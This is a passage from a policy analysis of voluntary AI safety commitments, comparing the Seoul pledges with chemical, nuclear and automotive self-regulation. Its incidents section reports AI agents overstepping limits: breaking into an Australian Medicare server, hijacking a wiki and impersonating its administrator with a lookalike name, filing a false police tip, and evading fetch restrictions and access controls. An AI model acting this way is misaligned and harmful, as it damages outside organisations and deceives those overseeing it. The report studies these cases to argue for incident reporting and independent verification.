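The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in the first days of February 2025, probably not by coincidence. The effect then stopped. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March, including xAI's draft, and the list still had twelve names in December. Companies that had missed the deadline had no new date to meet and nobody pressing them to publish.

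xAI met the deadline only if a draft counts. Its eight-page draft applied to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months but had not published one by the end of May. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and published the final framework on 20 August. So for half a year, xAI had a published framework that didn't cover the models people were using.

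The eight companies without a proper framework don't all deserve the same criticism. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, and 01.ai had largely stopped training very large models by early 2025, so neither had much to report. MiniMax and 01.ai also signed only days before the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu have no such excuse, since both had nearly nine months' notice and kept releasing ambitious models. The Chinese companies must assess the security of public chatbots before registering them with their government, but those filings mostly concern forbidden content, and people abroad can't use them to judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

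A published framework shows only what a company intends to do. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that grades AI companies, rated how far several signatories had put theirs into practice. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) gave its best rating, "substantially implemented", to Anthropic and xAI, and rated OpenAI as in progress. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. But the two best ratings relied on the companies' own answers to a survey. By July 2026 xAI was among three companies with failing grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That is a reason not to rely on xAI's answers, though it doesn't prove they were false, because the two exercises measured different things.

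### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework before almost anyone else, and still got into trouble over a single model. The order of events in 2025 matters here:

- On 25 March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, as an "experimental" version. Within days it had opened the model to all users of its free chatbot. It published no model card, the document in which a developer customarily describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
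- On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had done safety testing and would publish a model card when the model was no longer experimental.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page card. Several AI policy researchers complained that it was too thin to be useful. A fuller version at the end of the month mentioned outside testers without naming them.
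- In June Google declared the model generally available and published a long technical report.
- On 29 August *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had accused Google, in an open letter, of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, had organised the letter.

The parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outside testers of each model, with the dates of testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers. It told *Time* that those testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI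 had received the model only after its release.

Read literally, the commitments give Google a fair defence. None of the eight numbered promises mentions model cards. In a paragraph after them, the signatories affirm a list of current best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate ...". That paragraph sets no deadline, so a card published three weeks late still counts as a public report.

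Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence. That might justify a delay if only a few hundred testers had the model, but it makes little sense when anyone with a Google account could use it, because a dangerous model is no less dangerous when its maker considers it unfinished. Google's reply also shows how little commitment VIII requires. Companies promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, and Google eventually named three outsiders, but in a statement to a magazine that had asked about an accusation.

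The delay mattered because the tests had found that the model had reached Google's early-warning level for hacking, according to the company's June technical report. Reaching that level meant Google thought a successor might cross the actual threshold within months. The model had not crossed the threshold, so Google had not broken its own framework. But the result would have been useful to people defending computer networks, and they had no right to receive it by any particular date.

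### Scoring the promises made to the White House

The best practices listed in the Seoul text closely follow the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Nobody seems to have scored the signatories on the whole Seoul list, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on the earlier promises. Nine of the sixteen White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were also among the first to sign at Seoul. Nvidia, another of the sixteen, joined the Seoul commitments in 2025.

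The researchers broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. On security, for example, they asked whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each thing its documents showed it had done. Two researchers independently answered the questions for every company, 480 in all, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

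| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of the ten other companies | 41% |

The average for all sixteen companies was 53 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six are the six members of the Forum, which is not what adverse selection would produce. Membership itself can explain at most about 7 points of the 34-point gap, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for sharing information through bodies like the Forum on no more than two of the 30 questions. It is more likely that the members scored higher because they are rich companies at the front of the field, with staff whose job is to write such documents, and because the White House had companies like them in mind. The study can't show whether joining the Forum changed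 anything.

Results varied widely by subject. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The lowest average score, 17 per cent, was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The highest, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the companies made no models that produce these and mostly got the points automatically.

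The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. The two researchers gave the same first answer to 76 per cent of the questions, while two people tossing coins would agree on half, on average. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. A commitment to "advance privacy", for instance, does not make clear what a company has to do.

### Why a zero may not mean failure

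With one exception, the White House commitments did not require companies to tell the public how they were carrying them out, so a company could keep a promise in full and get no credit. A company that protected its model weights very well but never said so publicly would score zero for security, even though publishing the details might help a thief. The Seoul commitments have the same feature by design, because commitment VII lets companies give sensitive details to their governments and not to the public. An outsider who finds nothing therefore cannot tell whether a company did nothing or reported its work privately.

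Scoring published documents can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. A company that describes a programme well but severely underfunds it would keep its point.

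This makes the 17 per cent for security hard to interpret. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero must have security measures they don't disclose, and a few hardly develop models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about their security without revealing much, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify publishing nothing. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of compliance, and that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each promise. The EU learned the same lesson from its disinformation code in 2020, but the Seoul text, written four years later, doesn't reflect it.

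### Incidents that only the company could see

Frameworks and model cards describe what might go wrong. In 2026, AI developers also had to decide what to disclose about actual incidents. Several times during training and testing, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke into or misused real websites when they were supposed to be working on exercises.

| | Old German-language wiki | Australian Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
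|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When it happened | By May 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time | 18 July 2026 |
| Who found it | Unclear, but OpenAI apparently knew long before the public | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic |
| When the victim learned | Unclear | OpenAI emailed on 10 September, after 83 days | 7 October, after 81 days |
| When the public learned | Early September | September | 9 October |
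| Duty to report under the Seoul commitments | None | None | None |

The wiki case is the least clear of the three. According to Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, OpenAI's agents took over an old wiki and used it as a message board to help one another with their tasks. From 26 May, some of them posed as its administrator, using an account name in which one letter was a nearly identical Cyrillic character. Moody's account is second-hand, and he says only that "it seems" OpenAI knew many months before the news came out. If he is right, OpenAI kept quiet about an early sign that separate agents could find one another and cooperate in secret, which other developers would badly want to know.

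Far more is known about the Medicare case, because the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics service run by another, Services Australia. It read internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

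OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old training and test runs. The company told Services Australia 29 days later, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

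Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. A week earlier, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had apologised for the intrusion and its own response.

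The Philadelphia case was less serious but stranger. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

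The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They put the delay at two months, though the call came closer to three months after the tip. That gap includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to call the police, and only the second is really a failure to report.

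Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered the tip and other cases in which its models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic judged that all of these had done minimal harm. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid drawing attention to vulnerabilities in their systems. It had told each affected government agency and briefed the White House.

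### How much the companies looked for

The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, since nobody forced them to search old records for embarrassments. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. Most of those notices were private, so a researcher who scored OpenAI on its published documents would have missed nearly all of them. This is the problem of private compliance again, except that here the unpublished evidence favours the company.

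But the public learns only what a company looks for and finds. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins to outside systems after scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did) from hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission in August only because they were gathering files requested by METR, an outside reviewer. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

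Anthropic also disclosed how many records it had searched, whereas Facebook's count of deleted accounts came with no equivalent figure. Anthropic reported four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, and other developers could be asked to report both numbers too. Without the number of records searched, companies have an incentive not to look, because a company that never examines its records has no incidents to report and looks safer than one that does.

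### What the companies had to report

No clause of the Seoul commitments mentions incidents. A company must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but when its model breaks into a government website, it need not tell the government, the other signatories or the public. The Philadelphia police would therefore have had no sentence in the text to quote, unlike the parliamentarians who accused Google.

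California law came closer. Since January 2026, SB-53 has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The false tip clearly doesn't meet this definition, and the Medicare breach probably doesn't either. The wiki is harder to classify. OpenAI may have filed a report about it, but the state keeps these reports confidential.

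In Australia, it was still unclear in November whether the breach had broken any law, although the government was planning to require rapid notification, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). In the United States, a White House task force told companies after the October disclosures that reporting such behaviour at once was "not optional", according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). This has not been confirmed elsewhere, and such a statement would not by itself create a legal duty.

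In May 2026, shortly before most of this became public, the Frontier Model Forum set out its view of incident reporting in a brief. It argued that mandatory reporting should cover narrowly defined events, because too many trivial reports would make the important ones hard to find, and that near misses and lesser incidents should be reported voluntarily. It also recommended deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and wanted the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions.

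Some of this is sensible, since an official with 10,000 reports of models misusing link shorteners would have trouble spotting the one that mattered. But the summer's events count against the advice on lesser incidents. The Medicare breach is not known to have hurt anyone, so under a narrow definition it would have gone to the voluntary channel. The Forum's channel reaches six AI companies but not Services Australia. OpenAI's wish to analyse first also caused the delay that Kwon later regretted.

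A reporting duty could provide both speed and thoroughness by having two stages. Airlines report an accident immediately, and the investigation may take a year. OpenAI could have told Services Australia on 12 August that an agent had entered its server, and explained how in September. The Forum would be right to object to a rule that required the full explanation on the first day, but a short early warning would be consistent with all the arguments in its brief.

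The Seoul commitments get 1 out of 2 on who reports. The signatories agreed to make public their thresholds and safeguards, how they carry them out, what part outsiders play, and why they change their approach. Because these promises were specific, METR could count the missing frameworks. For incidents alone the grade would be 0, since each company decided what to disclose and when. The original disinformation code would also get a 1, and its successor a 2 for the largest platforms, because European officials can now demand their data. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. They could start by promising, at the next summit, that if their models break into an organisation's systems, they will warn it within a few days of finding out.

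## Who checks whether promises are kept

Anthropic's count of four serious break-ins in 481 million transcripts is only as reliable as its own search, unless someone outside the company can repeat that search. Verification means having an outsider with enough access check whether a company kept a promise. American chemical companies ran a safety programme for about fifteen years without requiring verification, then brought in auditors. American nuclear operators were inspecting one another within a few years of the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear inspections seem to have worked, while the chemical audits seem to have changed very little, so much depends on what the outsiders examine and who acts on their findings.

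### Responsible Care without auditors

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a voluntary environmental programme, the next year, and the American industry followed in 1989. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical companies in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, and describe it as probably the leading programme of its kind run by any industry.

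American members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out that these covered a company's actions rather than its results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

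The law requires American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

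Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The gap was small, about 0.045 standard deviations a year. Non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than in the late 1980s, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the yearly gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Their data give no sign that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

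Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme had little to do with the reductions.

Comparing members with non-members is tricky because companies choose whether to join. If the companies whose plants are hardest to clean up are also the most eager to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using the circumstances of a company's other plants. In their example, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute less than comparable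 plants, the programme is probably the cause.

Membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, based on data from 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the method relies on the assumption that ways of reducing pollution do not spread between plants owned by the same company. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, which used fewer plants, members' air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher in some versions of the analysis and no different in others. Members did not pollute less on average in either paper.

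By contrast, estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while fumes mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may well keep a promise that nobody checks if keeping it also protects them. AI developers similarly have their own reasons to stop thieves from copying a model, but much less reason to hold back a profitable model that endangers strangers.

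### What the auditors changed

By 2002 about three quarters of the programme's original activities had become legal requirements, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs the programme in the United States, responded by overhauling it, and from 2005 required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and must renew the certificate every three years.

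The American Chemistry Council approves the auditing firms, and a national accreditation board monitors them. According to the Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, auditors read a company's policies and records, watch people work, and interview staff to find gaps between what the company's procedures require and what employees do. The company should then close the gaps, and a company that fails to meet its audit obligations is accountable to the Council.

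Third-party certification of a company's environmental management is a real but limited check by outsiders. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that a company needs a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but does not need to reach any particular level of emissions. A heavily polluting plant with excellent paperwork can therefore pass.

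The published version of that study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared 821 plants before and after the change, with chemical plants outside the programme as the control group. Certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

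Both studies could have missed a small benefit, since emissions vary from year to year and serious accidents are rare. Vidovic and colleagues also mention two careful studies of ISO 14001, the general environmental standard on which the Council modelled its certificate, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. So auditing management systems can help, but it had little measurable effect in this case. King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would let Responsible Care achieve its promise.

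The American Chemistry Council's published figures still can't show whether membership in Responsible Care improves performance. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 audited facilities. It gives no figures for non-members, although the comparison with them was decisive in the 1990s.

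### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a government inquiry into the 2010 spill, described INPO's methods and considered it as a model for the oil industry.

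INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of around 20. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest are working specialists whom other nuclear companies lend for a single visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. It watches crews handle emergencies in a simulator and examines everything from maintenance to radiation protection. Unlike the chemical auditors, INPO's inspectors judge a plant's results as well as its procedures.

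INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of the nuclear companies in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. When the National Commission looked into this, there were 26 chief executives. About 40 per cent of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50 per cent were 2s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner INPO praised the plants that got a 1 and did not mention the others.

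Bad grades also cost companies money, because the mutual insurer that covers their plants against damage, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads the grades at INPO's office and charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that carries out its own inspections and can close a plant, backs up INPO's oversight. The two bodies meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) gave the first detailed account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island. Rees later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox).

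At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, embarrassment in front of other chief executives was not enough, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, then ordered the plant to shut. In 1988, more than three years after the first reports, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

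### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants became much safer. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) records that a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and that by 2007 most plants had none. Staff radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their former rates.

It is harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. If every chemical company had belonged to Responsible Care, the halving of emissions might have been credited to that programme too. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had strong commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. INPO's inspections did not catch everything, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe corrosion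 in the lid of the reactor vessel, which INPO blamed partly on the plant's poor safety culture.

The best evidence for INPO is probably how it works, since Peach Bottom shows that its inspections could lead to punishment, a link Responsible Care lacked. People who know both INPO's and the NRC's inspections also rate INPO highly. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has a stake in this view, though, because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

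INPO may also lose its industry-wide membership. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Of the other eight, Oklo hoped to join and three more said they might. One of those three, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. If the newcomers stay out once their reactors are running, the government will be relying more on INPO while INPO no longer covers the whole industry.

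INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), is weaker. Operators formed it after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to share lessons and good practice, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). WANO also sends teams that include foreign engineers to review plants, including each American one about every six years. But no worldwide regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's advice, and national regulators vary. The Japanese company that owned the Fukushima plant was a WANO member when the plant's reactors melted down in 2011. WANO is a less encouraging precedent than INPO, but a closer one for AI developers, because they sell the same models in many countries.

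### What AI companies agreed to let others check

Neither AI scheme includes anything like an INPO inspection. Under Commitment VIII of the Seoul text, signatories agree only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could keep this commitment by reporting that it involves no outsiders.

Other parts of the text go slightly further. Signatories agree to consider the results of outside evaluations, "as appropriate", and they endorse having external testers attack their models as good practice. But testing a model doesn't show whether a company has kept its promises. A tester can discover that a model is good at hacking without learning whether the company stopped work when its own framework required it to, or whether the model's weights are as secure as the company says.

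The Forum advises its members on using outside assessors, but it doesn't inspect their laboratories or grade their safety itself. It would need far more money to do so. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, whereas the Forum had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

The Forum may not be the right inspector. The National Commission blamed part of the oil industry's poor safety record on the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on its behalf. One industry representative said the institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost every operator could already meet. INPO stays out of public campaigns and legislation that promote nuclear power because taking part would damage its credibility. The Forum doesn't lobby either, but only because of its own policy.

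### The outside checks that exist anyway

Some developers let outsiders, including government institutes, examine their models, although the Seoul commitments do not require it. AISI tests models in Britain, and its American counterpart made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In both countries, developers decide whether and when to cooperate, which is why AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

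AISI can publish bad news. In August 2026 it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which made the incident awkward for AISI too. AISI also published its tests of the two GPT-6 Astra models. But it needs a company's permission to run further tests, which gives it some reason to be tactful about the results it publishes.

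A bad result from AISI does not stop a release. After the August disclosure and three similar incidents it had discovered on its own, Anthropic described changes to its security and said it planned an independent review. These responses were sensible but voluntary.

METR's work for Anthropic comes closer to checking what a company says about itself. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. At about the same time, METR ran a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside companies might escape control, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so Anthropic is not the only company to allow this kind of access.

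How much access evaluators get varies widely. METR had ten business days to try Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It took no payment for the work. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final wording.

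In October, METR published a review of a section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the chance that the company's models would cause a catastrophe. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

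The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, so even a modest review with limited access gave the public new information.

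Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, the veto makes the wider record hard to interpret. The public might never learn of a review that a company blocked, so published reviews may be more favorable than blocked ones.

The terms had improved by November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and a large amount of other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with models that can do AI research themselves. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

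| Check | Who grants access | What can become public | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the British and American institutes | The developer | AISI has published unwelcome results | Whatever the developer decides |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic did not redact or veto | Whatever Anthropic decides |
| METR's November review | Anthropic | Everything except redacted information, plus a note of any redactions that mattered | Whatever Anthropic decides |
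| INPO's inspections | Every member, as a condition of membership | Very little about any one plant | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, and possibly a shutdown |

Both AI schemes score 0 out of 2 on who checks, because a company can satisfy either without letting an outsider verify anything. The access that Anthropic gave METR would earn a 1, since outsiders saw evidence at the company's invitation, but it came from separate agreements that Anthropic does not have to renew. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, rose from 0 to 1 when it brought in auditors. INPO scores a 2, because its inspectors can look at the whole plant and can take what they find to a regulator. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a 1 is not enough, at least where the outsiders mostly examine a company's procedures.

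### Secrecy and what the nuclear case suggests

Developers can reply that wider access would be dangerous. A model's weights are worth stealing, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Outside testers also make mistakes. All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner, which had accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

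This is a good reason to choose inspectors carefully and limit what they can take away, but not to do without them. INPO's inspectors see nearly everything, but its reports on individual plants are confidential, so the public sees almost nothing. Its members also promise not to use what they learn from INPO for commercial advantage. Commitment VII of the Seoul text already makes a similar distinction between the public and trusted governments. An inspector could check whether a company had paused training by reading its internal records on site, without needing a copy of the model.

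INPO's staffing would be harder to copy. Nuclear utilities could lend engineers to inspect one another because, for years, most of them did not compete for customers. Google would have good reason to refuse a visit from OpenAI's engineers. An AI inspectorate would therefore need its own permanent experts and would have to pay them close to what the developers do, just as INPO matches industry salaries. That would be expensive, but INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million is a small sum for the companies that fund the Forum.

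Confidentiality is a bigger problem. INPO can keep its grades from the public without much harm because the insurer sees them, and because the NRC inspects the same plants and can close them. If AI developers copied only the confidentiality, the public would have to trust the inspectors as well as the companies. METR's November terms partly address this, because readers at least learn when a company has removed something important. But METR cannot take its concerns to an agency with the power to order a company to stop, as INPO did at Peach Bottom.

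## What it costs to break or leave a commitment

The executives who lost their jobs over Peach Bottom could not easily have left the regime, because a nuclear company needs a licence and would struggle to find insurance outside INPO. A signatory of the Seoul commitments can get out of them in several ways, none of which has so far harmed a company much.

### Four ways out

A company can openly withdraw from a regime, but it seldom needs to. It can instead stay listed as a participant without doing what it promised, rewrite the promise, or sign a newer one that replaces it.

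| Way out | Example | What would make it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing formally | Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in 2023 | Membership that brings something valuable, such as insurance or access to a market |
| Staying in without complying | Eight Seoul signatories had published no proper safety framework by December 2025 | Someone who checks, and who can name, expel or fine the company |
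| Rewriting the promise | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 | Someone who has to approve the change |
| Signing a newer pledge | European carmakers replaced a 1991 promise in 1998, seven years before it fell due | A rule that the old promise stands until the company has kept it |

A company that is expelled loses only the benefits of membership, which are worth far less than access to a market. In *Beyond Voluntary*, a history of the European carmakers' agreement on carbon dioxide, Milor (2025) recounts that officials told Japanese and Korean carmakers in 1999 that they could "volunteer" to cut emissions or face a law, and that if they could not adapt they would have to leave the European market. Both groups volunteered. Insurance premiums put similar pressure on nuclear operators.

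Breaking a promise can damage a company's reputation only if outsiders can tell who broke it. A company that says it follows a safety framework while ignoring it also runs some legal risk, because American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims. However, no regulator is known to have brought such a case over a Seoul promise.

Unlike the other consequences of breaking or leaving a commitment, a new law would affect the whole industry, including the companies that behaved well, so the threat of one encourages free riding. The carmakers' agreement is a good test of how well such a threat works on its own.

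### The carmakers' promise

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), whose members included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, promised that its members' new cars sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about a quarter less than the 1995 average of 186 grams for all new cars. Japanese and Korean carmakers later promised to reach the same level by 2009.

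ACEA's first offer had been much weaker. Milor, who worked from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, found that in 1997 the association offered a cut of 9.5 per cent, which the European Commission rejected as "business as usual". On 18 February 1998 the Commission showed the companies its first ideas for a binding law, which included financial penalties and even trade bans, and told them it would accept no target weaker than 140 grams. Twenty days later, ACEA offered 140 grams.

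So the threat worked, at least on the headline number. The companies got generous terms in return, as the text of their commitment in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) makes plain:

- The target covered the average of all members' sales, so no single company had a target of its own.
- The Commission's reports on progress would not name individual companies' results.
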